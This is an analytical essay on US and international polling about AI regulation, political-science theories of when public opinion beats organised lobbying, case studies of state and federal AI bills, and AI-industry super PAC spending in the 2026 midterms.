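Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in most other countries. In a 2026 survey of 37 countries by Gallup and Microsoft, which sells AI products, positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones everywhere except the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). People in the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta were also among the most worried. Ipsos's international surveys show a similar pattern, with people in much of Asia more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America.

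Gallup also found that people who often use AI tend to trust it more and worry about it less. Gallup senior scientist Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that the survey cannot show which causes which. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already trust it may use it more. He also suggested that general stress in a country may affect how its people feel about AI, which could help explain the results from Egypt and Palestine.

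Much less is known about China. In an Ipsos survey from 2024, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But Ipsos reaches mostly urban, educated people with internet access in China, and respondents there may be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes. The question was also about products, so it gives little idea of whether Chinese people would want their government to limit superintelligence, or whether the government would listen if they did.

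## How firm public support is and whether people vote on it

Sceptics reply that the majorities in these polls are shallow. Most people have spent little time thinking about AI regulation, so a pollster can get a large majority for a rule by describing it favourably, and that majority may shrink once opponents advertise against it. Even people who sincerely want the rule may vote on something else, such as the price of food.

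### How wording can inflate support

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Some people agree to be polite or to finish the survey sooner. Others agree because the statement sounds sensible and they have heard no argument against it. A pollster can check for this by giving half the sample the opposite statement. If most of one half agree that Congress should slow AI down and most of the other half agree that it should not, neither result is good evidence of what the public wants.

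*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely American voters conducted in June 2026, found that between 82% and 86% agreed with each of three statements about keeping AI under human control. Support was lower, between 59% and 71%, when the institute asked whether they supported or opposed three kinds of testing and review. People's tendency to agree with statements put to them may explain only part of the gap, because the two sets of questions also covered different proposals. The institute writes in its web summary that the size of the majority "depends on the question".

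People also make up opinions on the spot. In an experiment published in 1980, researchers asked Cincinnati residents whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third gave an opinion, although no such law existed. Something similar may be happening when two-thirds of both Democrats and Republicans tell the AI Policy Institute that they want Congress to authorise the federal AI testing office, which few of them can have heard of. Their answers may still reflect a real attitude, such as distrust of AI companies, but opponents of the office could probably change their minds about it quite easily.

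Pew lets people who are torn or indifferent answer "equally both", while Quinnipiac's question about daily life has no middle option. The results are still close. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and in Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives. This suggests that a middle option does not draw away a large share of worried people, since Pew's figure would otherwise probably be much lower than Quinnipiac's. The comparison is rough, because people can be concerned about AI without expecting it to harm them.

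The AI Policy Institute's question was closer to Pew's, but its middle answer was "totally neutral". Only 19% chose it, perhaps because someone with strong hopes and strong fears does not feel neutral. The poll found that 56% were more concerned, close to Pew's figure, and 18% were more excited, twice Pew's figure. These results suggest, though the samples differed, that Pew's "equally both" answer appeals more to people who would otherwise lean towards excitement than to people who are worried.

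People with strong feelings about AI are also mostly worried. In the institute's survey, 34% were "mostly concerned" and 5% "mostly excited". YouGov's *National Pre-election Study* (2026), which surveyed 3,915 likely voters in late October, found that 32% thought new data centres were very bad for the country and 9% very good. Including milder answers, 52% thought them bad, 26% good and 14% neither. Opposition was higher, at 72% to 21%, when Quinnipiac asked in September about an AI data centre in people's own community, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). This may be partly because Quinnipiac's question had no "neither" option, but people may also object to a data centre near their home without thinking data centres are bad for the country.

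### What people choose when they have to choose

In a forced-choice question, people pick between stated alternatives instead of agreeing or disagreeing with one. The AI Policy Institute used this format for most of its survey.

| More popular option | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards: 78% | No regulation: 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards: 66% | Ban on more powerful AI: 21% | 13% |
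| Ban on more powerful AI: 63% | No regulation: 17% | 20% |
| Required government review: 65% | Voluntary review: 22% | 13% |
| Government-led standards: 62% | Company-led standards: 24% | 14% |
| Local data centre with AI guardrails: 73% | Local data centre without AI rules: 6% | 21% |
| Local data centre with AI guardrails: 47% | No local data centre: 38% | 15% |
| No local data centre: 57% | Local data centre without AI rules: 21% | 22% |

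These results are hard to explain by agreement bias, because a respondent could agree with any of the options. They are good evidence that most voters prefer binding rules to none. But the 78% is probably too high, because the standards option included a promise to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control, while the no-regulation option, as the institute describes it, made users responsible for any illegal activity. The institute says it paired each option with its strongest objection, and the questions mentioned slower innovation as well as bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Even so, the industry would make a better case against regulation in an advertisement, by talking about new medicines, small businesses and China.

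The results are less encouraging for people who want a ban. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. But given a choice between mandatory standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, only 21% chose the ban. The proposals differ, since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. Still, many people who accept the principle behind a ban seem to prefer standards if they think standards will be enough.

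A supporter of a ban could reply that standards may not work. The survey offered people rules that would prevent AI from evading human control, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Similarly, 86% wanted a "guaranteed off switch", but the institute acknowledges that researchers treat reliable shutdown as an open problem. Respondents who knew this might have been more willing to choose the ban, or they might have concluded that the demand was unrealistic. After the veto of SB 1047, lawmakers left a similar demand out of their newer bills.

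Support for the data centre ban, which was worded the same way each time, fell from 57% to 38% when the institute described a data centre under guardrails on safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and jobs instead of one without AI rules. Those guardrails don't address electricity prices, water or noise, the reasons Quinnipiac offered to opponents of data centres, so some of the opposition may be about AI itself. Alternatively, the word "guardrails" may sound reassuring whatever the guardrails cover.

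On preemption, 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, 50% would let them do so until Congress passes a law, and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. The institute adds the last two groups and finds that 70% want states to keep some authority. It would be just as fair to add the first two, which gives 66% who would accept federal rules replacing state ones at some point. Half of voters seem open to something like the trade Leicht proposed, depending on what Congress put in the federal law.

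### How much the sample can show

The AI Policy Institute reports a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points, which is large for a sample of 1,007 people. The usual formula for a simple random sample of *n* people, 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*), gives 3.1 points when *n* is 1,007 and 4.2 points when *n* is about 545.

The difference comes from weighting. If too few young men answer, for example, the pollster gives more weight to each one who does, so the result depends more on a few people. The institute also gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks. Its survey is about as precise as a random sample of 545 people. YouGov's late October survey lost much less precision. It had 3,915 respondents, and its reported margin of error of 1.7 points is what a random sample of about 3,300 would give.

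This barely affects the main results, because a lead of 66% to 21% is far larger than the margin of error. It matters more for the institute's claim that partisan differences are "negligible". About 339 respondents were Republicans. If weighting reduced their effective number in the same proportion as the full sample's, it would be roughly 183, with a margin of about 7 points. On the off switch, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed. With about as many Democrats as Republicans, the true gap could be anywhere from a 12-point Democratic lead to a slight Republican one. Large majorities in both parties agreed, but the survey can't show precisely how far apart the parties are.

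The institute also used opt-in panels, which the margin does not account for. In 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar answers. This is some reassurance, although YouGov's panel is also opt-in.

### Which kinds of regulation people prefer

People may want regulation to protect people or to help an industry grow. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested these preferences in December 2025 with a conjoint experiment, in which 14,239 people in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States chose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, relied on government or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally. The proposals dealt with AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and respondents first read a balanced account of the benefits and risks in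 each area.

Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that put innovation first. If both aims came up equally often, safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. Safety probably won somewhat more often when the two proposals had different aims, because pairs with the same aim pull both figures towards 50%. That lead is still much smaller than the 86% to 6% for an off switch. Respondents also preferred government to companies and international to national rules, but only about a quarter as strongly.

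Americans, along with the British and Germans, were among the strongest supporters of safety. Americans also preferred government authority to self-regulation, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. That makes it harder to campaign for a treaty, though indifference is easier to overcome than opposition. In China, the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance and people preferred national rules, but general support for regulating AI was among the highest of the seven countries. None of the proposals concerned superintelligence, so preferences about it could differ.

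Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that politics mattered more there. Support for legal requirements also depended strongly on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. If Americans think the same way, a mild law that appears to settle the matter could reduce support for a stronger one.

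### How voters rank AI against other issues

Polls from around the November 2026 midterms seem to disagree about how much AI mattered. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority in NBC's exit poll called "AI data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial one. These are probably the same finding, since NBC and CBS have shared an exit poll in past elections. Yet Reason also cites an October NBC poll in which only 3% named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country.

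| Poll | Question | AI or data centres | Other issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | How big a factor in your vote | Data centres: over half, crucial or major | |
| AP-NORC, October | Among the most important issues in your vote | AI: 35% | Economy 85%, Iran war 64% |
| Gallup, October | How important to your vote | Data-centre construction: 30%, extremely important | Iran war 47% |
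| NBC, October | Single most important issue facing the country | Data centres: 3% | Cost of living came first |

EconoTimes reported the October figures from AP-NORC and Gallup. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as the leading issues in Gallup's poll.

The answers differ mainly because voters can call any number of issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. Suppose a pollster lists ten issues and each voter calls six of them major factors. The average issue is then a major factor for 60% of voters, but the most important issue for only 10%. An issue that a bare majority calls a major factor may therefore be only typical, which is why its rating has to be compared with those of the other issues on the list.

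The economy's figure also falls when voters can name only one issue, but by much less than the figure for data centres, which drops from over half to 3%. Hartig (2026) reports in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* that 84% of registered voters told Pew the economy was very important to their vote. In the Associated Press's survey of midterm voters, about four in ten called it the most important issue facing the country, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). About three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left at most about three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI.

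The results also depend on how strong an answer each poll counts. NBC's majority combines "crucial" and "major", while Gallup's 30% includes only "extremely important". Exit polls also ask people to explain a vote they have already cast, and some voters will choose any reasonable explanation on the list. NBC's own exit poll found that voters were most concerned about economics (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*).

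Christian Britschgi, who wrote the Reason article, thinks the 3% figure understates how much data centres mattered. Voters dislike data centres mainly because they expect them to raise electricity prices, so some who named the cost of living may have had data centres in mind. He also points out that nobody would have named data centres in 2024. Both points are reasonable, but they are evidence of anger about electricity bills and don't show that voters wanted tests for dangerous models.

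AP-NORC asked about AI as a whole, so its 35% is the best of these measures for AI safety advocates. More than a third of adults is a lot for a subject that was hardly an election issue a few years ago. But the 35% includes people worried about jobs, schools and data centres, and the question doesn't separate them from people worried about losing control of AI. 74% of voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI would become more important in politics, though someone can expect that without caring about AI.

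An issue can also matter to voters without changing how they vote. CBS News reports that most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed one and still voted mainly for Republicans. A Republican who opposes a local data centre may see little difference between the candidates on that issue, or may care more about immigration. To learn whether AI changes votes, a pollster would have to ask people to choose between candidates who disagree about both AI and other issues that matter to voters.

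### Warnings about extinction and about nearer harms

AI safety advocates have to decide whether to talk about extinction or about harms that people can already see. The Seismic poll, in which extinction ranked last, shows only what people worry about before anyone has tried to persuade them. The ranking seems to favour talking about the visible harms, but people who put extinction last may never have heard a serious argument that AI could cause it.

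In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure that someone addresses it. This doesn't establish that people are already convinced. Agreement bias could have raised the figure. The statement also combined two claims, so people who were unsure about the danger might have agreed because they wanted Congress to act.

A better test would show different warnings to randomly chosen groups and compare what people then support and do. It should measure both because the economic messages in the cross-country study shifted people's views but discouraged political action. A warning about extinction could also discourage action if it left people feeling helpless, or it could encourage it by making the issue seem urgent.

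Lundgren and Tallberg found that people more strongly preferred safety over innovation if they thought AI was risky, thought its effects on society were unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally. Warnings about extinction might make AI seem riskier, while warnings about jobs or children might seem more personal. But the researchers did not try to change these beliefs, so people who already favoured caution may have been more inclined to see AI as dangerous.

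Campaigns have tested messages about one of AI's nearer harms, the effects of data centres, with poor results. Shortly before the midterms, Democratic and Republican operatives told the New York Post that messages against data centres were performing badly. Reason cites an analysis of advertising in which Democrats who featured data centres tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Britschgi suggests that Democrats gained little by attacking data centres because candidates of both parties had turned against them. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the subject, which would make their advertisements look ineffective even if the advertisements won some votes.

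## When public opinion beats organised money in lawmaking

Most Americans want binding rules on AI, but few vote on the issue. AI companies employ lobbyists who read every clause of a bill that might affect them. Political scientists have long studied contests in which many people care a little and a few care a great deal. Their theories predict when the public will win, and the AI laws of 2024 to 2026 offer a rough test of those predictions.

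### Why a majority can lose

Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI firms $200 million each and would be worth $8 to each of 250 million adults. American regulators typically value a one-in-a-million cut in a person's risk of death at somewhat over $10, so the $8 could represent a very small gain in safety. The public would gain $2 billion and the firms would lose $1 billion, so the country would be better off with the rule.

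The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the firms may win anyway. Suppose a $10 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. That would save each firm $20 million on average, so any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. A citizen who spends an evening writing to legislators might raise the chance of passage by one in a million, which is worth less than a thousandth of a cent to that citizen. People who stay at home get the same $8 if the rule passes. Multiplying the benefit by ten would hardly change this, because each person's incentive to act depends on how much they gain by acting.

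Olson thought large groups organise mainly when they can make members contribute or can offer something that only members get. A union, for example, negotiates its members' pay and can spend some of their dues on politics. This makes the actors' union SAG-AFTRA a valuable ally for AI safety advocates, who have no comparable service to offer.

Olson's theory of collective action is a better guide to who will lobby than to who will win. It does not easily explain the environmental and civil rights movements, which recruited millions of people who could have left the work to others. Many joined out of moral conviction. Rich donors can also pay for a campaign on behalf of people who never contribute, as Dustin Moskovitz has done for AI safety. And citizens who vote anyway can punish a legislator without extra effort, as long as they know what the legislator did and care about it.

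### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few parties with much at stake or on many people with little at stake. This table uses his category names and adds AI examples.

| Type of politics | Who benefits | Who pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | A few | Many | Exempting AI companies from state laws |
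| Entrepreneurial | Many | A few | Mandatory testing of frontier models |
| Interest-group | A few | A few | Payments to artists for training data |
| Majoritarian | Many | Many | A testing laboratory paid for by taxpayers |

Most AI safety measures belong to entrepreneurial politics. They need a legislator, campaigner or journalist to act for people who have not organised, usually with the help of a scandal or disaster. Ralph Nader did this for car safety, and Congress passed a federal safety law in 1966 after the public learned that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him. Such victories are hard to defend because the companies will still be lobbying after the public has lost interest.

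Wilson's categories depend on what people believe a policy will do to them, so a policy can change category during a fight. A clause that favours one industry may advance easily as client politics until another organised group notices that it stands to lose.

### Quiet and noisy politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulate hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Few voters followed the subject, and organised managers generally got the rules they wanted. They had much less control over executive pay, an issue that angered voters. Culpepper summarised the pattern as "business power goes down as political salience goes up", a line quoted in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*.

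Managers did well in quiet disputes because they lobbied skilfully, sat on the informal groups that drafted rules, and dealt with politicians and reporters who deferred to their expertise. Culpepper, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), considers these tools more important than campaign donations. AI companies should be especially good at using them, since legislators often have to ask developers how a frontier model works. If Culpepper is right, people who track only super PACs are watching the more visible but perhaps less important part of the industry's influence.

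The theory comes from one area of business law in four countries, so it may not apply as well to AI. The public also has to be paying attention to the specific provision being decided. Anger about a data centre, for example, puts no pressure on a legislator who is quietly deleting an audit requirement.

### Whether policy follows opinion

The best-known evidence that ordinary Americans have little influence on policy comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among affluent people, defined as those at the 90th income percentile. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and whether the government made the change within four years.

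The views of middle-income people predicted policy quite well on their own. But when Gilens and Page put all three influences into one statistical model, the estimated effect was 0.76 for affluent people, 0.56 for interest groups and only 0.03 for middle-income people. They concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence. Several news outlets went further and called the United States an oligarchy.

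The middle and the affluent mostly want the same things, which makes their influence hard to measure separately. The correlation between their views is 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and it is still 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error. Bashir (2015) tested whether Gilens and Page's method could separate the influence of two such similar groups, using artificial data in which the middle had slightly more than half as much influence as the affluent. In more than a fifth of trials, the method estimated the middle's influence as practically zero. Bashir also looked at the 185 real proposals on which a majority of one group disagreed with a majority of the other. The middle got its way on 47% of them, so the affluent hardly dominated.

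In *Simulating representation*, Gilens replied that a check based on 2,000 random draws reproduced the study's margins of error almost exactly. That supports the arithmetic, but the result still depends on the correction for survey error. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) shows that modest changes to the correction alter the result, and argues that Gilens and Page almost certainly corrected too much.

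Enns's main target is a different test that Gilens had used, which kept only the proposals where rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points. This sounds sensible, but it can hide influence that is really there. Take some invented numbers:

| Poor people's support | Chance of passing if the rich like it more | Chance of passing if the poor like it more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | – | 35% |
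| 50% | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| 70% | – | 35% | 35% |

In each of the middle columns, a proposal's chance of passing rises by 10 points when poor people's support rises by 20. Pooling the columns gives a 35% chance at every level of support, so poor people seem to have no influence. This is Simpson's paradox, which Enns finds in Gilens's data. It doesn't explain the gap between the columns, which might reflect an advantage for the affluent or the wishes of politicians, billionaires or large corporations.

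Enns concludes that the data cannot separate the influence of different income groups, so he compares the whole public with organised interests, which is also the more useful comparison for AI. The odds of a policy change were about 22 times higher for the most popular proposal than for the least popular, and about 11 times higher with the strongest business support than with the strongest business opposition. This difference could be due to chance, so the safe conclusion is that both matter.

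This is encouraging for AI safety advocates, with two reservations. The interviewer in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires* (2026), a blog exchange with Enns, asked whether rich people still rule, at least relative to everyone else. Enns's article does not rule that out. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together, so the data cannot measure the influence of someone who gives a super PAC $25 million. Pollsters also tend to ask about proposals already in the news, so the quiet disputes in which Culpepper expects business to win are probably scarce in the data.

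An older disagreement is about whether influence matters if people get what they want anyway. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015) found that policy ended up about where it would have if lawmakers had listened only to the middle class. Gilens replied, as quoted in Enns's *Reconsidering the Middle*, that there was "not enough coincidence" for middle-income Americans to be satisfied with the result. Coincidence may fail in AI policy, because the people with the most money at stake want something quite different from the majority.

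### How often majorities get their way

Raising support for a law from 55% to 70% may make it more likely to pass and still leave it unlikely. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips measured both how much public opinion influenced state policy and how often the majority got the policy it wanted. They estimated opinion on 39 policies in all fifty states, combining national surveys with data on each state's population because few states have enough polls of their own. More popular policies were more likely to be law, but state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time.

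They also found that state policy matches majority opinion more closely on salient issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later study of immigration and health care, confirms with newer data that the gap between majorities and state policy persists. Nearly all American frontier AI law is state law, so these findings are more relevant to it than studies of Congress are.

Legislators' votes follow public opinion somewhat more closely than policy does. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time. One likely reason for the gap is that many popular bills never come to a vote. An advocate who counts only recorded votes will therefore overestimate how often policy matches public opinion.

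Money is a poor predictor of who wins in Washington. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) examined 98 issues on which people were lobbying between 1999 and 2002, and tracked each for four years. The research team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional staff and reviewed 20,000 lobbying reports, according to UNC Endeavors. The resources of the two sides explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

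Money could still be useful despite this finding. Rich organisations often had rich opponents, or poor allies who shared in their victories, and either would weaken the link between money and success. Existing policy may also result from earlier lobbying, so a company that spends money to keep it unchanged may be defending something it has already won. A study of active disputes also leaves out proposals that nobody dared to introduce.

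### Blocking a law and passing one

In Baumgartner and colleagues' study, defending the status quo predicted success better than money did. About 60% of lobbying campaigns for a change in policy failed. Gilens and Page's data show the same bias towards the status quo. When at least 80% of middle-income Americans favoured a change, they got it 47% of the time. The figure for affluent Americans was only slightly higher, at 52%.

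The bias exists partly because a bill has to pass several stages, and opponents can stop it at any one of them. Suppose a state bill must pass a committee and a floor vote in each of two chambers and then get the governor's signature. If it has a 70% chance at each of these five stages, its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

Blocking a law is easier than passing one, which usually helps AI companies because most places have no rules on frontier models. They lose this advantage when they want a new law. A company that asks Congress to override state laws has to win at every stage, while the states' defenders can stop it at any one of them. Defeating such a preemption clause is therefore weak evidence that the same people could pass a safety law.

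### SB 1047: a veto after two large majorities

California came close to enacting a demanding frontier AI law in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire auditors, take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply.

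Wiener was the kind of political entrepreneur Wilson described. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode co-sponsored the bill, and SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred people from Hollywood supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and leading venture capital firms opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. In August 2024, legislators dropped plans for a new regulatory agency, removed criminal penalties and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Both chambers then passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by the risk of their uses.

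The bill was hotly contested within the technology industry, but voters probably paid it little attention. A July 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, publicised by the Future of Life Institute, showed broad support for the bill. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found more opposition than support, but its question warned of heavy fines on small start-ups. Newsom could reasonably conclude that few Californians had a settled view of the bill and that even fewer would hold a veto against him.

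Twelve days before the veto, Newsom had signed two bills restricting the use of AI replicas of performers. SAG-AFTRA had campaigned for both. Performers were an organised group with a lot at stake, the kind of group Olson and Wilson would expect to succeed. The comparison with the vetoed bill isn't entirely fair, because the Hollywood studios had already accepted similar limits after the actors' strike of 2023, and the performers' bills threatened AI companies much less than the vetoed bill did.

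### SB 53: a cheaper law

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, again sponsored by Encode, and Newsom signed it. Trade groups still objected, but Anthropic endorsed the bill. The bill's disclosure rules drew on a report by experts whom Newsom had convened after the veto. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It has no shutdown requirement, and legislators removed a plan for independent audits before the final vote.

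There is little sign that ordinary voters followed SB 53 more closely than SB 1047. The biggest change was the lower cost to the companies. Leading developers already published safety frameworks, and the fines are small for companies of their size. By Olson's logic, if the rule in the earlier example cost each firm $2 million instead of $200 million, the $10 million campaign against it would save each firm only $200,000 on average, and nobody would pay for it. Advocates can therefore pass a law either by making the public care more or by asking for less, and in California they mainly asked for less.

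SB 1047 may still have been useful in bargaining, even though it failed. The veto made Newsom responsible for offering an alternative, and it gave the companies a reason to prefer a mild bill to another fight over a strong one.

### The RAISE Act: weakened after the vote

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, and in November Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target. The bill got less national attention than SB 1047 had, and probably few New Yorkers followed it.

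The important changes came after those votes. New York governors often sign a bill only once legislative leaders agree to amend it, and they negotiate the amendments in private. The bill legislators passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul's agreement removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the law, so the companies did not win on every point.

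This fits Culpepper's theory well. The recorded votes were public and lopsided, and the industry made its gains in private talks over the wording. Illinois's audit law is a partial exception, since it passed without any obvious surge in public attention to audits. But its audits check companies only against their own plans, which keeps the cost down.

### The 99–1 vote: a quiet clause becomes noisy

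In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill of about a thousand pages, and the House passed the bill 215 to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have opposed it.

Over the next six weeks, several organised groups realised they could lose from the clause and opposed it. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to losing their states' powers. Child-safety groups, unions, musicians and AI safety advocates joined them, and Steve Bannon campaigned against the clause on the right. Senator Ted Cruz tried to save it by tying it to federal broadband money instead of imposing it outright. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee protects musicians from AI imitations, briefly agreed to a five-year version with exceptions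 for children and artists. After critics called the exceptions too weak, she withdrew her support and proposed removing the clause, which the Senate did by 99 votes to 1.

Voters mostly sided with the states. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours regulation, collected polls on the issue in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). In one from May 2025, nearly three in five likely voters opposed a moratorium on state AI laws, as did half of Republicans. When asked about protecting children's safety and privacy online, 81% agreed that Congress should not stop states from making their own laws.

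But organised interests also helped defeat the clause. It had started as client politics, in Wilson's terms, and became a contest between organised groups once governors, attorneys general and musicians saw that it would harm them. Each had a good reason to lobby even if nobody else did, so they didn't face Olson's collective action problem. The vote also exaggerates how strongly senators opposed a moratorium. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause once it was clear that he had lost, so the 99 included people who still wanted one.

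### The executive order: the same opinion, a different result

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. Public Citizen reports a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, in which 57% opposed the plan and 19% supported it. Among Trump voters, 43% opposed it and 25% supported it. Republican governors and child-safety groups objected again, and congressional leaders left preemption out of the bill.

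On 11 December President Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, and other allies of the technology industry had pushed for it. The order came five months after the Senate vote, and public opinion had not moved in its favour since. The main difference was that opponents had needed to stop preemption only once in Congress, while a president can sign an order without winning a vote in either chamber.

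An order is also weaker than a statute. This one could put pressure on states, but it did not itself override any state law. It asked for a plan for a federal law that would, with exceptions for state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI. It made no such exception for frontier safety laws. Child-safety groups and local opponents of data centres are better organised than people worried about a catastrophe, and more voters share their concerns, so politicians who wanted to limit the backlash had more to fear from them. The 2026 House draft on preemption is a further attempt to get Congress to override state laws, which an order cannot do.

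### Europe: a ban and a delay in one law

The EU's 2026 amendment to its AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, shows both kinds of politics. It bans "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake naked pictures of real people, and it postpones the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates. Systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit and policing have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

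The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, after months of pressure from industry. Dozens of chief executives, including those of Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, had signed a letter that July asking for a two-year pause. More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the wider package of changes, but the timetable for high-risk systems was technical and few voters knew about it.

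The Commission's proposal did not include the ban. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of women and children and posted them on X. There was an immediate public outcry, and women's and children's groups could point to victims. European legislators then added the ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Few companies wanted to be seen defending apps that made such pictures, and most AI developers could comply at little cost.

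Salience explains the contrast well, but the delay has other explanations. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, so some postponement might have been sensible even without lobbying. The amendment also kept the duties in law, and the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models still began in August 2026. Still, legislators responded to a visible scandal with a new prohibition within a year, while giving companies more time to meet duties that affect how people get jobs and loans.

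## What the 2026 United States midterm elections showed

AI companies and their critics lobby legislators, and in 2026 they also tried to influence who was elected. The midterms on 3 November were the first national elections in which rival AI groups both spent heavily. Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and the industry's largest super PAC network did badly in the few close races it entered. The network's spending now looks less threatening than it did a year earlier. The results are weaker evidence that voters want AI safety measures, because the winners talked mostly about data centres, electricity bills and billionaires, and Republicans in close races were in trouble regardless of their views on AI.

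### Why the spending totals differ

By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had reported spending $72.3 million for or against federal candidates, based on the sum of Gage's figures for the two sides. Gage uses Transformer's tracker, which follows a chosen list of committees with known ties to the AI industry (Transformer, *About This Tracker*). Another tracker, run by the writer Molly White with its own list, puts AI spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

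Most of the larger totals in circulation measure something other than AI election spending. The $250 million figure in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) includes about $170 million from cryptocurrency groups, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

The AI groups' own totals are for money raised, not money spent on candidates. In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Together, these totals are about three times what the trackers found, but the trackers leave out what nonprofits spend on lobbying and general advertising. Leading the Future's three super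 PACs had reported raising only $75.8 million by July, according to White's newsletter Citation Needed. Some of the rest of the network's announced total was in its nonprofit, Build American AI, and that total may also have included pledges. The network still had just over $20 million in the bank after the election.

The federal figures also exclude state races, where Meta's network has mostly operated. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes spending by both sides in those races.

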